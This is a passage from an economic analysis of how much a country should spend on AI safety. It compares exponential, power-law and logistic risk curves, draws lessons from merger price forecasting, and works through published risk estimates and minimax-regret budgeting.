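| Exponential | 0.01 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Exponential with a floor | 0.02 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gentle logistic | −0.007 | none | 15.4 | none | 5.0 |
| Steep logistic | −0.11 | none | 5.8 | none | 4.0 |

The formula fails on both logistic curves because κ + 2 × s0 is negative. The value of the next dollar is rising, so a straight-line projection of that value never falls to the dollar's cost. The formula then gives a negative budget, which is meaningless.

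The formula fails on the power law with W = 122 for a different reason. The rate κ/s0 is constant on an exponential, with or without a floor, but on a power law it halves whenever spending doubles. The formula holds this rate constant, so it overstates how quickly the value of the next dollar falls and gives less than a third of the right budget. Holding κ constant instead fixes this and gives the earlier power-law approximation of 1.19% of GDP. But choosing whether to hold κ or κ/s0 constant means choosing a curve, so the formula still requires an assumption about shape unless the change in the budget is small. With W = 12.2, the change on the power law is only a fifth of the present budget, and the formula is accurate.

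Matched curves can disagree widely about the size of the change even when the present budget is almost right. Suppose W is so low that m0 is just 1.01. The exponential then implies raising the budget from 0.1% to 0.18% of GDP, and the power law implies raising it to 0.101%. The exponential's increase is 84 times the power law's, and the ratio stays the same as m0 gets closer to one. Hardly any welfare is at stake in such a case.

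Even an exact value of κ does not determine the optimal budget when that budget is large. The exponential with a floor and the shifted power law with a tail exponent of 1 have the same risk, elasticity and curvature (0.02) at the calibration point of 0.1% of GDP. With W = 12.2, both give a budget of 1.0% of GDP, but with W = 122, the exponential gives 11.4% and the power law 18.5%.

### How close to the optimum the measurement has to be

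Suppose Jones's baseline curve is the true one and W is 122, so the best budget is 15.8% of GDP. A researcher measures the risk and the elasticity perfectly at some lower budget but does not know the curve. She fits a power law or an exponential without a floor to that point and calculates the optimal budget from the fitted curve. The table gives the results for different measurement points. The curvature in the third column is that of the true curve.

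| Safety share where she measures (% of GDP) | Elasticity | True κ | Budget from the power law (% of GDP) | Budget from the exponential (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.07 | 3.5 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.35 | 10.7 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.69 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| 15.8 | 0.275 | 1.10 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Both fitted curves give the right direction at every point. But measuring the elasticity at spending of 0.1% of GDP leaves the recommended budget anywhere between 0.4% and 25.0% of GDP. Even a measurement at 5% of GDP, far more than any country spends on AI safety, gives two budgets that differ by more than a factor of two.

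The power law's budget improves steadily as the elasticity is measured closer to the optimum, but the exponential's barely improves until the end. The exponential has no floor, so it treats the whole risk as removable. To match the measured elasticity at 0.1% of GDP, it needs a rate of decline of 3.45, about half the true rate of 6.93 for the removable part. It therefore overstates how long further spending stays effective. At low spending, the true curvature is still much closer to the exponential's than to the power law's, but by the optimum the floor has brought it closer to the power law's curvature, which is 1.27 at that point.

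The choice of curve makes no difference at the optimum itself. The first-order condition there depends only on the level and elasticity of risk, so any curve that matches both satisfies it.

In principle, measuring the curvature would make up for measuring far from the optimum. At 0.1% of GDP on Jones's curve, κ is 0.0069 and m0 is 4.19, so the step formula gives a budget of 16.1% of GDP, close to the true optimum of 15.8%. The estimate is accurate because the removable risk on Jones's curve declines exponentially, which is the shape assumed in the formula.

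But the researcher can't estimate κ as precisely as the formula requires. If she overestimated it by 0.01, the formula would give 7.7% of GDP, and if she underestimated it by 0.01, the formula would give no sensible answer. To estimate κ to within 0.01, she would have to know to within 0.1% how much a 10% larger budget changes the effect of the next dollar.

### Lessons from forecasting merger prices

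Nobody has run a test of this kind on AI risk, but economists who forecast the effects of mergers have studied almost the same problem for decades. Before two competitors merge, either one loses some customers to the other if it raises its price. After the merger, the combined firm keeps the profit from those customers, so it has a reason to charge more. Economists call the strength of this incentive upward pricing pressure, and they calculate it from the share of lost customers who would switch to the merger partner and the partner's profit margin, both at current prices.

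In merger analysis, upward pricing pressure corresponds to the marginal benefit ratio. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, who helped write the 2010 American merger guidelines, wrote that it "only predicts the sign of changes in price" (reported in Miller, Remer and colleagues, 2017, *Upward Pricing Pressure as a Predictor of Merger Price Effects*). To forecast the size of the change, economists usually run a merger simulation, in which they assume a formula for demand, fit it to the elasticities at current prices, and solve for the prices that maximise profits after the merger.

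Crooke, Froeb and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Assumed Demand Form on Simulated Postmerger Equilibria*, examined how the assumed demand curve affects merger forecasts, and later researchers credit them with establishing that the forecasts are sensitive to it. Miller, Remer and colleagues (2016), in *Pass-Through and the Prediction of Merger Price Effects*, measured this sensitivity in simulated markets. They randomly generated 3,000 markets, each with four firms, and set the first firm's profit margin between 20% and 80%. For each market, they built four demand systems with the same elasticities at current prices, then simulated a merger of two of the firms under each system.

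All four demand systems predicted higher prices, but the median rise was 8% with linear demand, 9% with logit demand (a standard model of consumer choice), 18% with the "almost ideal" system that economists often fit to consumer data, and 30% with log-linear demand, which has constant elasticities. In one market in twenty, the rise was at least 28% with linear demand and more than 400% with log-linear demand.

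Such differences would change decisions. Miller and colleagues measured how often a simulation would put a price rise on the wrong side of a 10% threshold. When true demand was logit, simulations that assumed log-linear demand wrongly predicted a rise above 10% in 34% of cases. When true demand was log-linear, simulations that assumed linear demand failed to predict a rise above 10% in 47% of cases.

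The median price rise varies fourfold, while the safety budget under matched curves varies almost eighteenfold with W = 122. The budget probably varies more because it moves further from its starting point. A typical merger in the experiment moves prices by tens of percent, but the optimal safety budget can be many times the present one.

### What a measurement of curvature repairs

Merger economists can often learn about curvature from pass-through, the share of a cost increase that firms pass on to their customers. Pass-through and the elasticities together provide most of what a forecaster needs to know about how demand bends near present prices. First-order approximation uses them to calculate the price rise without assuming a demand formula. *Approximating the Price Effects of Mergers* (Miller, Ryan and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a single step of Newton's method, which follows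 the tangent to the firm's first-order condition at the present price to the point where it crosses zero. The step formula for safety budgets does the same with the logarithm of the country's first-order condition.

The approximation is exact when demand is linear and costs per unit are constant, and it becomes precise as the pricing pressure shrinks towards zero. Its accuracy in other cases can't be predicted from theory, so the researchers tested it in experiments. In the 2016 experiment, with pass-through known perfectly, it was more accurate in 93% of cases than simulations that used a wrong demand system. When true demand was logit, its median error was 0.2 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a simulation that assumed the almost ideal system. The size of the advantage depends on the design of the experiment. In that last comparison, the approximation was more accurate in 99%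 of the markets in 2016 but in only 79% in 2012.

The method did worst where demand was most strongly curved. With log-linear demand, the median error was 10 percentage points, even though the method had perfect information about pass-through. This is probably because the result of a long step depends on the curve's behaviour further along as well as its curvature at the start, which is also why the floor and the shifted power law give different results.

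Errors in pass-through quickly make the approximation less accurate. When Miller and colleagues let each measured value differ from the true one by up to 90%, the approximation was about as inaccurate as an ordinary simulation with the wrong demand system. With errors that large, a cruder method was more accurate. It uses pass-through only to pick the demand system that fits best, then runs an ordinary simulation with it. The researchers excluded the true system from the choices, since no real market follows a textbook formula exactly. With perfect information, the cruder method was still at least as accurate as the other simulations in 90% of cases.

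A rough measurement of curvature could help with AI budgets in the same way. With an error of 0.3 in κ, the step formula would be useless, but the measurement would still distinguish an exponential (κ near 0) from a pure power law (κ near 1). It would not distinguish the exponential from the curve with a floor or from either logistic, since all four have κ close to 0 at 0.1% of GDP.

AI policy has no equivalent of pass-through. Economists can infer the curvature of demand from how a firm changes its price when its costs rise, but only because they assume the firm was already charging the most profitable price. A country with a marginal benefit ratio of 12 is far from its optimal safety budget, so how it adjusts that budget when researchers become more expensive reveals little about the risk curve.

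Miller and colleagues found in 2017 that upward pricing pressure alone, without any measure of demand curvature, predicts price rises quite well when demand is linear or logit. In one of their examples the pressure is 0.214 and the true price rise is 0.190. The method works in these cases because two errors roughly cancel. Firms pass on less than their full cost increase, but they also raise prices in response to each other. When demand is more strongly curved, the method understates the rise. There is no reason to expect a similar cancellation for safety budgets, which differ widely across matched curves with the same m0.

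These experiments all use artificial markets. Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, noted that there was little evidence of how well simulations had predicted the effects of actual mergers. They also thought that neither economic theory nor observation of an industry gives a sound basis for choosing the demand formula. An expert who relies on a simulation should therefore show how the forecast changes under other formulas. Jones's Monte Carlo exercise would not meet this standard because it uses only one form of risk curve.

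### Two ways for risk to rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner do try more than one form, though for a different relationship. They imagine that an AI system has taken over the economy and that its rapid growth has side effects which gradually endanger humanity. A planner has to decide beforehand whether to build such a system. Instead of the power law from Aschenbrenner's model, they use two formulas in which the hazard rate responds less strongly to consumption, C:

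hazard = ε × ln(C)

and

hazard = h × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1))).

Under the first formula, the hazard keeps rising as long as the economy grows. The second formula caps the hazard at h, and the parameter ζ sets how fast it approaches that cap.

The choice seems to make a large difference. In their preferred case, with a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, they conclude that the planner should never build the system if the hazard follows the logarithm. With the ceiling, the planner accepts a hazard of up to 0.0088% a year.

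Much of this contrast comes from the numerical method. If ε were zero, the system would be safe and the planner would build it, so some small positive ε must also be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner note that their program could not distinguish the threshold from zero, but it can be calculated from the starting value of C, which their tables imply is about 47,000. Measured in discounted years of life at the highest possible utility, faster growth adds about 0.093 years and the hazard removes about 23,000 × ε years. The two are equal when ε is about 0.000004. At that threshold, the hazard is 0.0044% a year at the start and about 0.017% after a century, which is similar to the hazard the planner accepts with the ceiling.

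The same problem affects their estimates of what the planner would pay to remove the risk. With a risk aversion of 1 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 99.99% of consumption every year under the logarithm and only 1% under the ceiling. But the hazard starts out about ten thousand times as large under the logarithm. If they had set the ceiling at the highest level the planner accepts, as they did with ε, the payment would have been 99.99% under both formulas, because at either limit the planner is exactly as well off as without the AI system.

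The form of the risk curve matters more for a patient planner. With a risk aversion of 1, a planner who discounts at 3% accepts a starting hazard of 0.93% a year under the logarithmic form and 1.5% under the form with a ceiling. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the figures are 0.07% and 0.37%, more than a fivefold difference. The patient planner gives more weight to later centuries, when the logarithmic hazard is still rising and the hazard with a ceiling has long since levelled off.

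## What is known about the elasticity and the shape

Researchers have judged, but not measured, how AI catastrophe risk responds to safety spending. Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, although all of Gan's results depend on it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism, but not as an estimate that a regulator could rely on.

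### Present spending

An elasticity means little without the level of spending it applies to. The running example assumes spending of 0.1% of GDP, which is $31 billion a year for the United States. Actual spending is probably much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that in 2020 the whole world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds, less than a three-hundredth of $31 billion. They consider this a great underestimate for their purposes, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo when regulation blocks a risky product, as well as work that also aims to prevent smaller disasters.

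Spending on AI safety has surely grown since 2020, but the newer figures cover only parts of it. According to Gan, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. If every AI company devoted the same share to safety, the industry would need more than $500 billion a year of research computing for safety's share to reach $31 billion, and it probably has far less. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, suggest that the American government might spend up to $10 billion over a decade on AI safety and governance, which is only $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of GDP.

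The difference matters because an elasticity of 0.01 means that each dollar reduces risk much more when the budget is small. At $1 billion a year, a 1% increase costs $10 million instead of $310 million, for the same fall in risk. If the elasticity is 0.01 at $1 billion, the exponential's rate of decline has to be 310 instead of 10, and its optimal budget at W = 122 falls from 20.5% of GDP to 1.9%. The power law's optimal budget falls only from 1.16% to 1.12%, because it depends mainly on the product of the elasticity, the risk and the value of survival. The ratio between the two budgets therefore falls from almost 18 to less than 2. At W = 12.2, it falls only from 14 to 10.

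Someone who accepts the original exponential would reply that the elasticity at $1 billion can't be 0.01, because it would be 0.0003 with a rate of decline of 10 and about 0.0001 on Jones's baseline curve. Jones called 0.01 plausible without saying what level of spending he had in mind. At $1 billion, that figure is about 90 times the elasticity on his baseline curve.

### A $400 billion programme against three risks

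Shulman and Thornley give the most explicit published estimate of how much a given sum would reduce risk. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%.

The 1.85% comes from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

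1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%,

and a constant risk per decade that adds up to 17% over a century is 1.85%. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least five billion people, which humanity might survive.

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They consider a large set of possible worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, with each kind appearing as often as our evidence suggests, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The low figure is enough for their argument because a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion to Americans even with conservative assumptions, and the programme would still break even at 0.062 points. Since 0.1 points was chosen to clear that threshold safely, it is not a best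 guess at the slope of the risk curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless use it to estimate β, the constant elasticity of the hazard with respect to consumption in their model. The programme leaves at most

1 − 0.1/1.85 = 0.946

of the risk. For the cost, they start from world consumption of $72.5 trillion a year, growing at 2% and discounted at 5%. Over ten years that is worth $626 trillion today, so giving up $0.4 trillion leaves 99.936% of consumption. The elasticity must then satisfy

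β > ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936) ≈ 86.7.

With β at 86.7, a world that gave up 5% of its consumption would still face 0.95^86.7, or 1.2%, of the risk. Using Shulman and Thornley's preferred 0.5 points instead would raise β to about 490, and giving up 1% of consumption would then remove 99% of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β to 2 in their own simulation, partly to make the illustration clear. At that value, giving up 5% of consumption removes about 10% of the risk.

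Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the exercise says nothing about whether a constant elasticity is reasonable. A power law in safety spending shows how much this matters. Take Ord's $100 million a year as the starting point, or 0.00014% of world consumption. The programme then multiplies spending by 464, and the elasticity that turns this into a 5.4% fall in risk is

−ln(0.946)/ln(464) ≈ 0.009.

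That elasticity is close to Jones's 0.01. But on this curve, spending 5% of world consumption removes only 9% of the risk, compared with 99% on the other curve. Starting from $1 billion a year instead of Ord's figure raises the elasticity to 0.014 and the reduction to 11%, so the result doesn't depend much on which figure is used. The same judgment about one programme can therefore imply that spending 5% of consumption removes almost all of the risk or little of it, depending on the curve.

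Trammell and Aschenbrenner do draw one conclusion about shape, which is that returns must diminish somewhere. If the first 0.064% of consumption removes 5.4% of the risk, returns that never diminished would remove all of it by the time spending reached 1.2%. They say the conclusion holds if the estimate is right to within three orders of magnitude, but by their numbers an overestimate of more than about 85-fold would invalidate it. The conclusion also does not help to choose among the curves considered so far, because returns eventually diminish on all of them, including the logistics.

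The estimate also seems to contradict Jones. In his baseline, the first dollars cut the risk at a proportional rate of 6.93 × 0.5, or about 3.5, so spending 0.1% of GDP removes about 0.35% of the risk. The estimate's rate of 86.7 is 25 times as high. Part of the gap arises because that rate measures the programme's cost against world consumption. Shulman and Thornley have the United States in mind, and measuring the cost against American GDP lowers the rate to about 37, which is 11 times Jones's.

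The rest may reflect different risks. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion goes to pandemics, on vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI gets at most $10 billion, or 3% of the total, though it accounts for more than half of the combined risk. The whole 0.1-point fall could come from fewer pandemics and nuclear wars even if the AI work achieved nothing, so the 86.7 should not be read as an estimate for AI.

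### Gan's fit to two judgments

Gan's model is at least about AI. It covers the period in which AI systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. The hazard in any month is

(state risk + step risk) × e^(−S).

State risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use for a month. Step risk is the danger of moving to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and it protects against both. Each month of research adds

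σ × (½ + ½ × √(share/5%))

to S, where the share is the part of the company's computing that goes to safety and 5% is its usual level. The first half needs no dedicated computing and might come from studying systems the company has already deployed. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

The main numbers come from two judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The first, which sets the overall level of danger, is that the chance of losing control is 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The second is that the chance is about 40%, a cumulative hazard of 0.511, if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this second regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share. To bring the cumulative hazard down from 1.386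 to 0.511, a year of research has to reduce the later hazard to about 37% of what it would have been. The exact figure is 36%, because some danger persists during the pause, and that gives a σ of 0.086 a month.

The 40% therefore described a system of regulation, not a year of research. The year comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which lists the 75%, the 40% and the 18 months as targets taken from the example, σ as a fitted value, and the square-root returns as an assumption.

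The policy that takes computing from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. It starts with more than a third of all computing in safety and returns that share to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. Keeping the share at 14.8% throughout takes as much from customers but leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe. Gan got the fall from 25% to 14% by lowering the starting hazard while keeping the proportional effect of the pause the same. This guaranteed almost the same proportional benefit, so the result is not a second piece of evidence.

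The model implies a much higher elasticity than Jones's. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% cuts the cumulative hazard by 38%, an average elasticity of 0.44, or 0.24 when measured on the probability of catastrophe. The safety share here is the share of one company's computing used for safety during a short and dangerous period, and a country that doubled its safety spending today would not double that share.

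Gan's robustness checks mostly change parameters. Changing how much of the hazard is state risk, or how much of it comes late, moves the 51% by less than half a percentage point. Lowering the regulator's 40% to 30% gives 43%, and raising it to 50% gives 58%, so the result depends heavily on the one judgment about how much a safety regime would help.

Other checks come closer to changing the shape. Gan varies the returns to safety computing and the part of learning that needs none, but reports how these affect who should pay for safety, not the resulting risk. A separate exercise covers 13 versions of the technology. In one of them, knowledge loses half its protective value by the end of development. In another, safety research benefits from the growth in total computing as well as from its share. Converting some of the reported probabilities to cumulative hazards shows how widely the benefit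 varies when the safety share rises from 5% to 14.5%:

| Safety technology | Fall in cumulative hazard (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 37 |
| A quarter of baseline productivity | 12 |
| Knowledge loses value as AI advances | 29 |
| Research benefits from total computing | 52 |

All 13 versions keep the factor e^(−S). The factor itself assumes little, because Gan measures knowledge by the protection it provides, and one unit of S is by definition the amount that cuts the hazard by 63%. The versions do assume that accumulated knowledge never makes the next unit harder to find. Each year of research then leaves 36% of the hazard it started with, so two years leave 13% of the original hazard. If discoveries instead became harder, one year could still leave 36% of the original hazard while two left 22%. The AI Futures Project's judgment is about a single regime and is consistent with either case.

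### Estimates at different levels of effort

Most published estimates give the level of risk but not how it would change with effort. For example, Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

Greenblatt's estimates come closer, with a 75% risk of takeover when there is almost no dedicated effort and 7% under his most favourable plan. In terms of cumulative hazard, that is a fall of 95%, from 1.386 to 0.073. His plans have no price tags, but one can ask what elasticity they would imply. Suppose that the effort rises a thousandfold, from $1 billion a year to a little over 3% of American GDP. The average elasticity of the hazard would then be

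ln(1.386/0.073)/ln(1000) ≈ 0.43.

If the elasticity were 0.01 at every budget, a thousandfold increase in spending would remove only 7% of the hazard. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's view that a determined effort could nearly eliminate the danger, and thinks money is a large part of such an effort, should reject this pure power law. The elasticity could still be 0.01 at today's budget and rise at higher budgets, as on an exponential or logistic curve. A sceptic can answer that most of Greenblatt's reduction comes from political will, such as a readiness to slow down, and that money alone would achieve much less.

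### What a second point would settle

Estimating the risk at two widely separated levels of spending would help far more than estimating the elasticity more precisely. Suppose someone could estimate the risk if the country in the running example spent 10% of its GDP on safety instead of 0.1%. The table lists that risk for each matched curve, along with the optimal budget for that curve as a percentage of GDP. The two shifted power laws have tail exponents n of 0.1 and 1.

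| Risk at 10% of GDP (%) | Matched curve | Budget, W = 122 | Budget, W = 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Power law | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.79 | Shifted power law, n = 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.57 | Exponential with a floor | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | Shifted power law, n = 1 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.37 | Exponential | 20.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.17 | Gentle logistic | 15.4 | 5.0 |
| under 0.01 | Steep logistic | 5.8 | 4.0 |

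The exponential and the power law differ by more than half a percentage point here, so even a rough answer would be useful. For the shifted power laws the risk at 10% of GDP has a simple formula,

R(10%) = 1% × (1 + 0.99/n)^(−n),

and one can solve it for n. If the answer is 0.5%, give or take 0.1 points, n lies between about 0.4 and 6. With W = 122, the optimal budget is then between 15% and 20% of GDP. Without the second point, this family alone allows anything from 1.2% to 20.5%.

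An answer below 0.37% for the risk at 10% of GDP would be especially informative, because it would imply that over some range of spending, each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, as on a logistic curve. If that never happens, the exponential is the most optimistic curve through the calibration point, and the risk can't be lower than 0.37%.

But that inference requires a good estimate of the elasticity. An exponential with an elasticity of 0.018 instead of 0.01 would also produce the gentle logistic's 0.17%. Jones changed the elasticity he used tenfold within a few months, so an answer of 0.17% would not be strong evidence of a threshold.

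Curves that also share a second point can still have different optimal budgets. The exponential with a floor and a shifted power law with an n of about 0.54 both give a risk of 0.57% when spending is 10% of GDP, but with W = 122 their optimal budgets are 11.4% and 16.4% of GDP, respectively. The curves differ at higher spending, where the floor stops the exponential's risk from falling below 0.5%.

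If the risk curve is logistic, a second risk estimate at spending of 10% of GDP is too far past the threshold to locate it. An estimate of almost zero there fits both a steep curve with a midpoint of 1% of GDP and a curve with the highest possible midpoint, 2.9%. At W = 122, the optimal budget is 2.5% of GDP for the first curve and 11.6% for the second. A third estimate at 3% of GDP would distinguish the two curves, because the first leaves almost no risk there and the second leaves about 0.6%.

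### Why such answers would be weak evidence

There are good reasons not to trust experts' answers to these questions very far. Shulman and Thornley mention a finding by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts, that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded survey questions. They also report that on two of four AI benchmarks, the best results in June 2022 fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% probability ten months earlier. Anyone could check those forecasts within a year, but nobody will ever be able to check an estimate of the risk at spending of 10% of GDP if the country does not spend that much. A single catastrophe, or its absence, would also be little evidence of whether the risk had been 0.4% or 0.9%.

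The question is also ambiguous. For the United States, 10% of GDP is $3.1 trillion a year, and there are far too few safety researchers to absorb it. The money might have to pay for something else, such as compensating people for AI products that arrive years late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count such forgone consumption as a sacrifice for safety, but a survey respondent who thinks of research grants would not. A respondent who counts it might expect a small remaining risk, and one who doesn't might expect a large one, even if they agree about the facts.

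The existing estimates combine different kinds of effort, including regulation, political support and computing. Placing any of these estimates on a curve against GDP requires deciding what each kind of effort would cost, and that decision can affect the result as much as the expert's answer.

A more basic problem is that experts may not have a separate opinion about each level of spending. An expert who assumes that every extra $100 billion removes a fixed share of the remaining risk will give answers that lie on an exponential, and one who assumes the same of every doubling of spending will give answers that lie on a power law. Fitting a curve to those answers only recovers the expert's rule of thumb. It would be more informative to ask what the money would buy at each level, and then how much each purchase would lower the risk, although each step adds guesswork.

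Averaging experts' risk curves can also produce a shape that none of them believes in. Suppose two experts both think that the risk falls exponentially with spending, one at a rate of 1 and the other at a rate of 19, and agree that the risk is now 1%. Their average elasticity is 0.01, as in the running example. If spending were 10% of GDP, one would expect a risk of 0.91% and the other 0.15%. The average is 0.53%, compared with 0.37% for an exponential with their average rate. The average curve falls more slowly because the experts disagree about the rate, not because either expects safety research to become harder.

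## Choosing a budget without knowing the curve

In Gilson's interview article, Jones takes the view that the disagreement between the curves hardly matters, because every reasonable budget is far above what countries spend today. He says he can't give an exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". If he is right, a government can raise its budget now, before it knows the shape of the risk curve.

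### More than now, but not always 1% of GDP

The claim holds up well as a statement about direction, because more spending is worthwhile under all five matched curves whenever the marginal benefit ratio at the present budget is above one. The ratio is more likely to exceed one if present spending is very low. Suppose the United States spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and faces a 1% risk. Even with the cautious W of 12.2, more spending is worthwhile if a 1% increase in the budget lowers the risk by 0.00026% of its current level. A power law with an elasticity of 0.01 at that budget would justify spending about $36 billion a year.

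The claim that a country should spend at least 1% of GDP is much less secure. If the elasticity is 0.01 when spending is 0.1% of GDP, as in the running example, the power law gives a budget of 0.12% of GDP when W is 12.2 and 1.16% when W is 122. The budget falls below 1% if W is less than about 104.

Even the conclusion that spending should rise has exceptions in Jones's own work. He notes that the best budget is zero if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. The best budget is also zero in about a third of his simulation runs, while in nearly all the others the budget should be "way bigger".

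### Averaging the risks, not the budgets

If a government considers the exponential and the power law equally likely, and W = 122, the optimal budget is 20.5% of GDP under the exponential and 1.2% under the power law. The budget with the highest expected welfare is 15.2%, which is above the 10.8% midpoint of the two.

As with an uncertain rate of decline, the government should average the risks at each level of spending and then find the best budget for the average curve. The first-order condition becomes

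(1 − s)^(−2) = 122 × ½ × (0.101 × e^(−10s) + 0.1 × (s/0.001)^(−1.01)).

At the midpoint of 10.8% of GDP, another dollar of safety spending is worth $3.31 if the exponential is true and 9 cents if the power law is true. The average is $1.70, more than the dollar it costs, so the government should spend more than 10.8%. Under the power law, the value of another dollar can fall close to zero but not below it, so it does little to offset the large benefit under the exponential. Even if the government puts only a 10% probability on the exponential, the best budget is 4.0% of GDP, more than three times the best budget under the power law.

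With W = 12.2, averaging the two budgets leads to overspending instead, because the midpoint is 0.93% of GDP and the best budget is only 0.15%. Under the exponential, the most valuable dollar of spending returns $1.23, so a 50% chance that the exponential is right makes that dollar worth about 62 cents. The power law's share of the expected benefit has to cover the rest of the dollar, and it does so only for the first small sums spent.

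Jones's headline average, 8.1% of GDP, is the mean of 10 million budgets, each optimal for a country that knows its own parameters. A country that doesn't know them has to choose one budget for all the cases. If we treat his parameter ranges as probabilities, the budget that maximises expected welfare is about 10.6% of GDP.

But that figure counts the cost of safety once rather than in every year of the period. With the cost counted every year, the first dollar is worth 52 cents on average, and the best single budget is zero. Spending would still be worthwhile in some of the runs, but the country can't tell whether any of those runs matches its situation.

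Weighting all five matched curves equally gives a budget of 13.2% of GDP with W = 122 and 3.2% with W = 12.2. The equal weights are arbitrary, because nobody has a good basis for saying that a steep logistic is as likely as a power law.

### What a wrong guess costs

Regret is the welfare a country loses by choosing the budget that suits one curve when another is true. The table gives it in years of consumption, with W = 122. Each row is a budget, and each column is a curve that might be true.

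| Budget (% of GDP) | Exponential | Exponential with a floor | Power law | Gentle logistic | Steep logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 (best for the exponential) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 15.4 (best for the gentle logistic) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 11.4 (best for the floor) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5.8 (best for the steep logistic) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0 |
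| 1.2 (best for the power law) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Spending too little is the more expensive mistake here. A country that spends 20.5% of GDP when the power law is true loses 0.21 years of consumption, or about $12,000 per American. If it spends 1.2% when the exponential is true, it loses 0.69 years, or about $39,000.

With W = 12.2, the asymmetry reverses. Choosing the exponential's 1.7% of GDP when the power law is true loses 0.013 decades of consumption (0.13 years), while choosing the power law's 0.12% when the exponential is true loses only 0.0017 decades (0.017 years). If the exponential is true, the benefits at this scale barely exceed the costs, so a country that misses them loses little. If the power law is true, almost all the extra spending is wasted, and it continues for ten years.

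The argument that it is better to be safe than sorry therefore depends on W. It requires both a large catastrophe and at least one plausible curve on which a larger budget would remove enough risk to pay for itself by a wide margin. People often argue as though the size of the catastrophe were enough. The steep logistic meets the second requirement even at the lower scale. If the steep logistic is the true curve and the country sets its budget by the power law, the loss is 0.72 years.

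A government that doesn't want to assign probabilities to the curves can choose the budget that minimizes the largest regret across them, a rule called minimax regret. With W = 122, that budget is 11.8% of GDP, and its largest regret is just under 0.1 years of consumption. With W = 12.2, it is 2.5% of GDP, and its largest regret is 0.21 years.

These budgets are not far from the ones that equal weights produce, which is mildly reassuring. But minimax regret depends only on the most extreme curves on the list. When W is 122, leaving out the two logistics makes no difference, because the exponential and the power law produce the largest regrets. When W is 12.2, leaving them out lowers the budget from 2.5% to 0.38% of GDP. The government therefore still has to decide whether to include the steep logistic, even though it doesn't have to assign it a probability.

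### Gan's fixed rules for safety research

Gan applies minimax regret to AI safety and finds that a regulator loses surprisingly little by not knowing how well safety research works. In Gan's model, the regulator has to fix how an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before finding this out. For each of 11,804 candidate rules and each of the 13 versions of the safety technology, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe with the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could achieve.

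In the main case, the best rule puts 14.5% of computing power into safety. This rule does exactly as well as the informed choice in the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capability. In those versions, the chosen rules lose at most 0.28 percentage points across all the budgets and assumptions about the period after development that Gan considers.

A separate limit sets how much the regulator can sacrifice here. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during development. The regulator minimises risk within that cap, so it is best to use nearly all of it whether or not safety research is productive. This doesn't show that a regulator can ignore the safety technology when choosing how much to sacrifice. A country would face a similar problem if it fixed its safety budget at, say, 5% of GDP and then asked how to spend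 it. The shape of the risk curve matters much less for that question than for choosing the budget.

Gan's other result supports this reading. When safety research also speeds up capability research, the worst regret in the main case rises to 5.9 percentage points. Faster progress changes how many services customers lose, so an informed regulator could choose more safety within the same cap. The regulator could remove all of the regret by learning whether safety research speeds up capability research, but none by learning whether safety research is unproductive.

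A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in Gan's baseline, the chosen rule has no regret, but the probability of catastrophe is still 97%. Gan also notes that measuring regret in probabilities makes differences look small when catastrophe is nearly certain under every option.

### An upper limit from the 1/e rule

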